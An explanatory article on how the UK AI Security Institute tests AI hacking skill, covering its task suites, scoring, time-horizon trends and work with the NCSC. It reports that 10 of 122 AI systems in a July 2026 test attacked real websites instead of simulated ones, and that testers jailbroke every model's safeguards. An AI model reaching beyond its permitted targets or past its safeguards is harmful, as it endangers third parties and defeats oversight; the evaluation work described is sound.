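# How the UK AI Security Institute measures AI hacking skill, and its work with the National Cyber Security Centre

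## The two organisations and what they test for

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. It tests frontier AI models, the most capable models of the day, for abilities that could endanger the public, including hacking. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and advises the country on defending its computer systems. It assesses who might attack Britain and how, helps review some of AISI's cyber tests, and uses the results to advise organisations on their defences.

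### AISI's remit and its lack of powers

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small team that the government set up in 2023 and soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. BusinessCloud reported that GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, was to join the taskforce's advisory board. In November 2023, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Its mission, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast and unexpected advances in AI.

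The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary who announced the change, told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications. He listed cyber-attacks among these risks, along with chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI was already doing cyber work before the change, and covered it in its first technical post in May 2024.

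AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

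Developers share models with AISI under voluntary agreements, often before release, and AISI tells them about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them. AISI is not a regulator. It cannot demand a model to test and, as Eastern Eye noted, it does not approve or ban models. In April 2026 this arrangement gave AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public for fear of its hacking skill. No other government body outside the United States had access, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

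Five months later, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion piece by Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The piece says access was restored after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. However, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that AISI had stated in a letter that September that, by Anthropic's account, nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not give the full list. He said that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about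 the permanence of any outcome".

The terms had not changed by the end of November 2026. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation, but placed no duty on them. AISI can test models that developers share, models already on sale and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A new model may have no AISI score because the developer withheld the model, or because the US government asked the developer to do so, so a missing score is not evidence that the model is bad at hacking.

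### The NCSC's side of the work

The NCSC studies which states and criminal groups threaten Britain, what methods they use and which systems they could reach, and it advises companies, hospitals and councils on how to protect themselves. It judges that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI could not conclude this from its tests alone, because testing a model does not show who wants to attack a power station or how well its operators have defended it.

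The two organisations have published joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI. In October 2026, Narayan announced that they would also work with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

People also move between AISI and GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director in autumn 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the appointment was likely to strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont has since returned to GCHQ. In August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that Henry de Zoete had become director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer. Neither seems to have come from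 GCHQ or the NCSC. De Zoete was the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the creation of the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung had earlier led a team at OpenAI. AISI's published list of leaders doesn't include a head of cyber testing, so it is unclear whether that person has an intelligence background, though some of the wider staff do.

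### The vocabulary of an attack

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner did not intend. For example, a shop's website might have a password-reset page that sends the reset link to any address a visitor types in. An *exploit* is the code or method that takes advantage of the flaw. In this case, it could be a short script that requests a reset of the manager's account and has the link sent to the attacker's inbox.

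*Initial access* is the attacker's first foothold in a network. For example, a receptionist opens a fake invoice, which lets the attacker run commands on the reception computer. That machine seldom holds much worth stealing, so the attacker goes on to others, perhaps with a saved password that also opens the payroll server. Security specialists call this movement between machines *lateral movement*.

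A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. "Unlocked", for example, might be split into "un" and "locked". Testers set a token budget to cap how much text a model may process in one attempt. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself. If someone asks for help sorting holiday photos by date, a chatbot replies with instructions, while an agent opens the folder, renames the files and looks elsewhere for any missing dates.

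To do this the model needs a *scaffold*, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. A familiar example is the coding assistant on a programmer's laptop, which passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. Scaffolds can change results a good deal, so a score reflects both the model and its scaffold. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, by almost 40% compared with the best model in a minimal scaffold.

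*Safeguards* are measures that limit what users can get from a model once it is on sale. A common example is a chatbot refusing to explain how to get into an ex-partner's email. Developers also use filters to scan conversations for signs of hacking and monitor accounts for misuse.

### Why AISI switches the filters off

AISI removes many of these restrictions for its capability tests. If it left them on, a model asked to attack a practice server could fail because it refused or because it lacked the skill, and AISI could not tell which from the score alone.

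AISI has also found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested. The safeguards are improving, and the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But a determined attacker could still spend several hours on this. In 2026 AISI's specialists got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. A developer can also loosen its filters for selected customers, and someone who steals a model's parameters gets the model without the filters.

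A score with the filters off overstates what an ordinary customer can get from the public product. It is closer to what an attacker could use after defeating the safeguards, and AISI tests the strength of those safeguards separately.

Eastern Eye reported that in July 2026 AISI gave models unrestricted internet access during a cyber test, and that 10 of the 122 AI systems in the test targeted real websites instead of simulated ones, without causing harm. AISI reported the incident to the NCSC and to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and acknowledged that it should have supervised the models more closely.

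### Capability, uplift and harm

Most of AISI's cyber scores measure *autonomous capability*, meaning what a model can do when given a target and a set of tools but no human help. How much the model helps a person and how much damage will follow are separate quantities that each need their own evidence, though public discussion often treats an autonomous capability score as a measure of one or the other.

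*Uplift* is the difference a model makes to the person using it, so measuring it means testing people with and without the model, rather than the model alone. AISI's clearest published example comes from biology. It asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A cyber version would give two groups the same target and let only one use the model. AISI lists "human uplift studies" among its methods, but does not apply every method in every field.

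*Harm* is what happens to real victims. It depends on how many people want to attack, whether they adopt the new tools, whether the target has fixed its flaws and how quickly someone notices the intrusion. When AISI published its trends report in December 2025, the government said the report contained results of controlled tests and was not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today".

One of the three can be high while another is low. A model too weak to finish a break-in might still help a beginner a great deal by explaining each error message. A model that can finish one unaided may add little to a state hacking team with years of practice and its own tools. Even a large uplift does no damage to a network whose owner has already fixed its vulnerabilities. The three are probably connected, since a model that can carry out an attack can usually also explain it, but how closely is disputed.

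### From questions to simulated networks

AISI's earliest tests relied on chat questions. In this method, which AISI described in a September 2024 post, testers put hundreds of questions to a model and a program marks the answers. It is quick, but it measures only knowledge. A model may be able to name the right command for every stage of a break-in and still get stuck when the first one returns an error.

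Hacking tasks address that problem by making the model act. In a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained exercise long used in hacking competitions, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. Describing an attack well earns no credit. The change from one method to the other was gradual, and the government's figures for success on cyber tasks go back to 2023.

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* gives the dates of the main steps. AISI had begun testing models before their release by February 2024. In April, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly. AISI's May update gave a first public snapshot of results on cyber, chemical and biological abilities, on agents and on safeguards. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Developers have since replaced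 both models, so those results are now of historical interest only.

The growth of AI agents led AISI to develop its methods further. In late 2023 the best models finished fewer than 5% of the software tasks in AISI's autonomy tests that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they finished more than 40%. Models that can handle tasks this long need longer tests, because in a real intrusion the attacker gets in, looks around, finds a password, moves to the next machine and starts again. A short exercise covers one or two of these steps. AISI therefore had *cyber ranges* built, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt the whole sequence. In early 2026 it published results for seven models on two of them. AISI kept using the short tasks because they are cheaper to run and make it easier to see which skill a model lacks.

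## Short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty

AISI calls its collection of short hacking tasks the narrow cyber suite. It contains about 95 capture-the-flag tasks that a model must solve without human help.

The tasks cover vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, among other skills, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *Vulnerability research* is the search for flaws in software. For example, a program might set aside memory for a 64-character name but never check the name's length, so a longer name overwrites whatever is stored next to it. An attacker who controls the extra text can sometimes take over the program. *Reverse engineering* means working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code, as analysts do with malware.

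*Web exploitation* is the same kind of work on websites. A customer who changes the order number in a web address and sees a stranger's invoice has found a simple flaw. *Cryptography* tasks depend on mistakes in how a program encrypts data, such as using a key twice when it is safe for only one message.

Two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped AISI build the advanced tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In some, the model has to write exploits for memory flaws, and in others it has to unpack malware with disguised code. AISI has released Inspect Cyber, a version of the software it uses to create and run such tests, so other researchers can write similar tasks. But it keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, so they can't check whether the tasks AISI rates as expert deserve that rating.

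### The four levels

AISI grades each task by the experience a person would typically need to solve it. The table gives the number of tasks at each level in a 70-task subset that AISI uses to compare new models with old ones.

| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cyber security, such as a data analyst | 18 |
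| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The boundaries between levels are rough. The AI Security Institute's trends report of December 2025 put the apprentice level at less than a year's experience, rather than one to three years. The labels describe people and can mislead when applied to a model. A model can solve an expert task without knowing much of what someone with ten years in the job has usually learned, such as how companies set up their networks, which systems are worth attacking and when to give up on an idea.

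The full suite had 96 tasks at AISI's last published count. AISI keeps the 70-task subset so that new models are tested on the same tasks as earlier ones. If it added hard tasks only for a new model, that model could score lower than an older one that was worse at hacking. Of the 70 tasks, 62 are below expert level, so a model that solved all of those and no expert tasks would still average 89%. The results by level are therefore more useful than the overall average.

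### How AISI produces a score

A model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so AISI runs each task repeatedly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* averages results for the two lower levels over ten attempts per task for models up to Claude 4 Opus, and over five for models from GPT-5 onwards. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens at these levels and 50 million for practitioner and expert tasks.

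A model that runs out of tokens fails the attempt, even if it was close to the answer. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

AISI scores a model on each level by averaging its success rates on the level's tasks. Suppose a level had two tasks, and a model solved the first in all five attempts but the second in only one of five. Its success rates would be 100% and 20%, so its score for the level would be 60%. This average, called *pass@1*, estimates how often a single attempt will succeed.

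AISI also uses *pass@5*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts. The same model scores 100% on this measure. Pass@5 is a better guide to what an attacker can do when failed attempts have few consequences, for example when they have a copy of the target program on their own computer and can keep trying. Pass@1 is more relevant to attacks on a live company network, where the attacker may get only one attempt before a defender notices.

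### From apprentice tasks to expert tasks

In late 2023, the best models solved apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time. The AI Security Institute put the figure at just over 10% for early 2024, and the figure had reached 50% by late 2025.

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. One did so later that year, and a year after that the best models were solving most of them. By then, these models had little or no room left to improve on the easier levels. The Decoder reported that every current frontier model had been fully solving the basic tasks since at least February 2026. GPT-5.5 reached 99% on practitioner tasks that spring.

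Models went from completing half the apprentice tasks to completing all the basic ones in a few months, but some of this sudden jump may come from a change in the tests. The 50% figure comes from a report on models released up to October 2025, which may have used a different set of tasks from the 2026 evaluations. Scores have clearly risen at every level, but exactly how fast they rose in those last few months is uncertain.

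### The expert results of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks in AISI's April 2026 evaluation. Soon afterwards, AISI evaluated GPT-5.5 and, according to The Decoder, scored it at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%. OpenAI published a third set of AISI figures, this time with error margins, in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Average success on expert tasks | Implied successes in 105 attempts | Source |
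|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first evaluation | 73% | 77 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, in the GPT-5.5 evaluation | 68.6% | 72 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5, in AISI's evaluation | 71.4% | 75 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's documentation | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 70 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 55 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 | The Decoder |

The counts in the third column are inferred from the percentages. On pass@5, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4%, which are 19 and 15 tasks out of 21. Five attempts at each of 21 tasks make 105 attempts, and every average in the table corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 105.

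The error margins are also consistent with 21 tasks. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval has a margin of ±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)). With *p* = 19/21 and *n* = 21, this gives 12.9 percentage points, the margin OpenAI printed beside GPT-5.5's pass@5 score. The same formula gives GPT-5.4's margin of 19.8 points.

With so few tasks, small differences in score mean little. In AISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by three successful attempts out of 105, which AISI treated as within the margin of error. OpenAI's documentation gives GPT-5.5 the second-highest average of any model AISI had tested, so the order of the top two differs between the two accounts.

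It is unclear why Mythos Preview has two figures. AISI may have rerun the tasks or changed the set slightly. The newer version of the model that AISI received after its first evaluation is an unlikely cause of the lower score, because that version did better on cyber tests. The 4.4-point difference amounts to five attempts, as does the gap between GPT-5.5's two averages, so chance could account for both.

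The gap between these two models and the next pair is wider, at roughly 14 to 24 points. The published margins still overlap, running from about 51% to 83% for GPT-5.5 and from 33% to 72% for GPT-5.4. However, both models faced the same kind of tasks, and probably the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would be more precise than comparing the margins. GPT-5.5 also solved four more tasks at least once than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 is probably the better hacker, though 21 tasks are too few to say by how much.

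### A 12-hour task in 11 minutes

One of the tasks in AISI's GPT-5.5 evaluation was a reverse-engineering problem that took a human expert about 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved it in about 11 minutes, at a cost of $1.73. That is roughly 65 times as fast as the expert. No task in the suite is longer than 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The price was low even for a model. In its comparison with open-weight models, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $15.17 per task on a group of tasks it solved every time. The prices and the tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide to what such work costs.

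The example shows that a task that takes a person a long time can be quick for a model. Much of reverse engineering is reading unfamiliar machine code and keeping track of what each part does. A person gets tired and has to take notes, while a model can read thousands of lines in a few seconds. If an attacker already has the program and knows what to look for, a model could save them most of a day and a half of skilled work.

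GPT-5.5 took 11 minutes on a task that took an expert 12 hours, but this is only one task, and probably one on which the model did unusually well. AISI has timed only a few people on its longest tasks, and another expert might have finished much sooner or later. The price of a successful run also leaves out the failed ones. If a model solved a task in one of five attempts at $1.73 each, the solution would cost $8.65. That is still very cheap, so the cost of failed runs matters less here than the help built into the task. Someone had already chosen the program, made sure the problem had a solution and provided a flag to confirm when it was solved.

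### What a short task leaves out

Even AISI's expert tasks test specific skills in isolation, as AISI acknowledged in its Mythos Preview evaluation. A real attack can last days or weeks, and the attacker has to remember earlier findings and recognise when they become useful.

Irregular, which helped build AISI's advanced tasks, has tested GPT-5.5 on both short challenges and longer operations. The model solved every one of Irregular's own short challenges at least once, averaging 98% for attacks on simulated networks and 92% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It was much less reliable on CyScenarioBench, where it has to combine its skills in a longer operation. It solved 7 of those 11 challenges at least once but succeeded in only 26% of attempts on average, according to OpenAI.

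A short task also comes with a guarantee that there is something to find, which helps a great deal. Someone searching well-maintained real software may spend a week on a promising crash and then learn that it is useless to an attacker, as most crashes are.

OpenAI tested this kind of search by having GPT-5.5 look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including web browsers. The model worked for days and found credible memory flaws, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. It was weakest at deciding which leads deserved more effort and at turning crashes into something an attacker could control. In a capture-the-flag task, some of those decisions are already made, so a model could score 90% on expert tasks and still have this weakness.

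Specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, also got mixed results. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on their capture-the-flag tasks and on a test of finding vulnerabilities, but when the specialists probed its hacking skills themselves, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The short tasks also have no defenders. In a self-contained exercise, a model can try a thousand passwords and use up only tokens, but on a monitored network the tenth wrong password might lock the account and prompt an investigation. Irregular's short challenges do include a group on evading defences, where GPT-5.5 had its lowest score, 54%. AISI doesn't list evasion among the skills in its own short tasks, so they may provide little evidence of whether a model could stay hidden.

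These omissions matter less when a person supplies the missing parts. A criminal who has already planned a break-in could give a model one encrypted file or one suspicious program, much as AISI does, and the model's score would be a fair guide to how well it would do that task. The scores are a weaker guide to whether a model could run the whole operation.

### When the best models run out of tasks

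A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to full marks that their scores no longer show which is better. The two lower levels of AISI's suite became saturated first, then the practitioner level. The expert level still left some room for improvement in spring 2026, but GPT-5.5 had solved 19 of what were probably 21 tasks at least once. A later model could score higher only by solving those 19 more reliably or by solving the remaining two.

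Saturation also affected the longest tasks. AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within that budget, and the sixth every time when AISI removed the cap. The expert tasks that GPT-5.5 still failed must therefore be ones that AISI expects a human expert to finish in under eight hours. Tasks that take experts longer are evidently not always harder for models, so adding longer tasks alone might not make the suite hard again.

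AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap partly because, without it, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate time horizons, its measure of the length of task a model can handle. The cap keeps scores low enough to compare, but it understates what the best models can do.

Other testers have the same problem. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless", according to Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it benefits if customers believe that public tests have stopped working, but AISI's figures support the same conclusion.

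The short tasks can still distinguish between weaker models. AISI could use them to tell apart two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and match each to an earlier closed model. The tasks are of little use for ranking the newest closed models, and AISI would learn little from a near-perfect score by one of these beyond what it learned from GPT-5.5.

AISI's results for the GPT-6 generation come from a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that had no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

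Irregular has also moved to a harder suite, FrontierCyber, which tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, twice the older model's rate.

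## How fast the measured skill has grown

AISI's difficulty levels show that models have improved, but they are a poor measure of how fast. It is hard to say, for example, whether a rise from 50% to 100% on apprentice tasks is a bigger advance than a rise from 0% to 50% on expert tasks. AISI therefore also measures a *cyber time horizon*, the length of cyber task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 80%. A task's length is the time an expert would take to do it. This puts early and recent models on one scale, so AISI can calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

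The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied it to software work.

### From expert hours to a time horizon

The tester first needs to know how long each task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

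The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. The tester fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success changes with human time. The model's 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve falls to 80%.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

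The 16 minutes is the expert's time, and the model may need much less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for eight hours. GPT-5.5 needed 11 minutes for the reverse-engineering task that takes an expert 12 hours.

The success rate is also an average over tasks that can differ greatly. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Sonnet 4.5 probably also fails some 16-minute tasks every time.

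### The equation behind the horizon

Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that stays close to 100% for very short tasks and sinks towards zero for very long ones. One way to write it is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)))

Here *P* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. The number *a* sets the height of the curve, and *b* sets how sharply success drops each time the task length doubles. A computer searches for the values of *a* and *b* that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely.

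At the 80% horizon, *P* is 0.8. Rearranging the equation gives exp(−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. Taking logarithms then gives *a* − *b* log₂ *t* = ln 4, which is about 1.386, so the horizon is:

*t*₈₀ = 2^((*a* − 1.386)/*b*)

At 50%, the 1.386 becomes zero and the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*). METR writes the same curve with the 50% horizon *h* and a slope β, where *a* = β ln *h* and *b* = β ln 2. In that notation, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

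A hypothetical model with *a* = 3.6 and *b* = 0.6 would have a 50% horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. It would have a 92% chance of completing a four-minute task and a 15% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes this model's horizon about five times shorter. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' horizons became four to six times shorter. If *b* stays about the same from one model to the next, both horizons grow at the same rate. The measured doubling times were close, at 207 days for 50% success and 204 days for 80%.

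The AI Security Institute may use the same curve. It credited METR with the method behind its 2025 estimate, but its description of the 2026 estimates gives no equation, so the details could differ.

To find a growth rate, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the models that were the best of their time. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *D* months, it is *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*D*) after *m* months.

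### From eight months to 4.7

In its trends report, the AI Security Institute put the 50% horizon at less than ten minutes in early 2023 and more than an hour by mid-2025. It estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the horizon becomes about 2.8 times as long each year.

The institute called the eight-month figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. One possible reason is that it tested later versions of some models released before 2025 but plotted them at their original release dates. This makes the early models look better than they were at release, and growth since then look slower.

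In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about 5.9-fold a year. The estimate measures growth from late 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Progress did not necessarily speed up between November and February, although The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* presented these figures as upward revisions made within a few months. The eight-month estimate includes the slower years of 2023 and 2024, which the 4.7-month estimate mostly leaves out, so the two are compatible with a single change of pace around the end of 2024. The human times may also have changed, since AISI used experts' estimates for the earlier figure and later had timed attempts for some tasks.

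AISI published the February figure in May 2026, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported. By then it also had results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

### What the trend predicted for eight-hour tasks

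Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, had a 16-minute horizon. Eight hours is 30 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 4.9 times to reach it.

At 4.7 months per doubling this takes 23 months, until about the end of August 2027. At eight months per doubling it takes 39 months, until about the end of 2028.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after Sonnet 4.5. In AISI's tests, the model solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The faster trend would have put the horizon at about 40 minutes by the time of the announcement, and the slower one at just under half an hour. If Mythos Preview's results amount to an 80% horizon of eight hours, it arrived about 17 months ahead of the faster trend.

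These dates are approximate because they start from one model's score, and AISI's fitted line may pass above or below that score. Mythos Preview's eight-hour horizon is also uncertain because AISI has so few long tasks.

### Six long tasks and a 12-hour ceiling

Six tasks are a small sample of the eight-hour hacking problems AISI could have chosen. A model that reliably solves 80% of such problems and always fails the rest would solve all six in a random sample about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Even a model that could solve only 61% of them would solve all six about 5% of the time.

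Mythos Preview's perfect score is strong evidence that it can solve most problems of this kind, but weaker evidence that it can solve 80% of them. Repeating the six tasks shows how consistently the model solves those six, but gives little evidence of how it would do on others. As AISI acknowledged, a bigger sample could include long tasks that models find harder, which would lower the estimate, or easier, which would raise it.

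The upper end is even less certain. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and we can only see where a model's success rate drops if it fails some of the long tasks. If a model solves all of them, its results would look much the same whether its 80% horizon was 12 hours, two days or longer.

AISI measures this uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. It draws 1,000 random samples from its own tasks and runs, fits the curve to each sample, and looks at the spread of the resulting horizons. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the range extends to very high horizons. Bootstrapping can't remove the uncertainty, because every sample is drawn from the same suite, which has no 20-hour tasks.

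Near the end of a suite, better results can also lower a model's estimated horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment in which METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Without the easy failures, the best-fitting curve stayed high for longer and then dropped more steeply.

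AISI's newest results may have a similar problem. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed some expert tasks that take a person less than eight hours, while Mythos Preview solved every longer one. A curve that assumes success falls with task length cannot fit this pattern well, so the models' exact horizons deserve little weight. Both models were still clearly far above the old trend, which in late 2025 put reliable success at tasks that take a person well under an hour.

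### Why AISI keeps the token cap

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates horizons, though it allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks. It keeps the limit low mainly so that it can compare early and later models. If AISI had given early models 2.5 million tokens and later ones 50 million, part of the measured growth would have come from the bigger budget.

The cap also keeps success rates low enough for AISI to calculate a horizon, as does its simple scaffold.

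AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that recent models gain more from large budgets than older ones do. The cap therefore probably makes growth look slower than it is, as well as understating each model's skill. The 4.7-month figure is best read as the pace of improvement at a small, fixed budget.

### How accurate the human times are

AISI has only a few timed human attempts at its six longest tasks, and none for nearly two-thirds of the suite. METR has the same problem. According to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its updated suite.

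Estimates of this kind can be very inaccurate. METR compared timed attempts with one another and with earlier estimates. It concluded that 80% of timed attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of about four. If AISI's estimates are about as accurate, a task it lists at eight hours could easily take a typical expert three hours or 20 hours.

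Errors that change every task's time by the same factor don't affect the doubling time. If all the experts AISI asked were twice as slow as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the number of doublings between two models would stay the same.

Errors in task length that grow with the length of the task change the measured doubling time. Suppose a horizon seems to rise from 15 minutes to 8 hours in 23.5 months, which is five doublings of 4.7 months each. If the eight-hour tasks really take four hours and the short ones are correct, there were only four doublings, and the doubling time is 5.9 months. METR thinks its time estimates for most of its longest tasks are probably too high, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. AISI's estimates for its longest tasks could have the same bias.

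AISI accepts that its baselines are imperfect, but argues that human time is a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. It measures how much harder one task is than another, unlike, for example, a panel's opinion that a task is "hard".

### Leaving out one model at a time

AISI's trend also depends on a small number of models, because it includes only those that were the best of their time, and there had not been many since late 2024. One unusually good model near the end could therefore make the whole trend line steeper.

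AISI checked for this by removing each model in turn and recalculating the trend. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, the climb from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 20 to 25 months, compared with 23 months at a doubling time of 4.7 months. The choice of models therefore matters much less than whether the doubling time is 4.7 or eight months.

The recalculations are good evidence that no single model drives the result. They would not reveal errors that affect all the models, because every recalculation uses the same tasks, human times and token cap. They also leave out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came after the estimate.

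Some errors shared by all models cancel out in the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues note that if a suite's one-hour tasks happen to be easy for models, every model's horizon will be too long. They are therefore more confident in the slope of their trend than in any one model's horizon. The same is probably true of AISI's estimates, as long as its tasks are about equally representative at every length.

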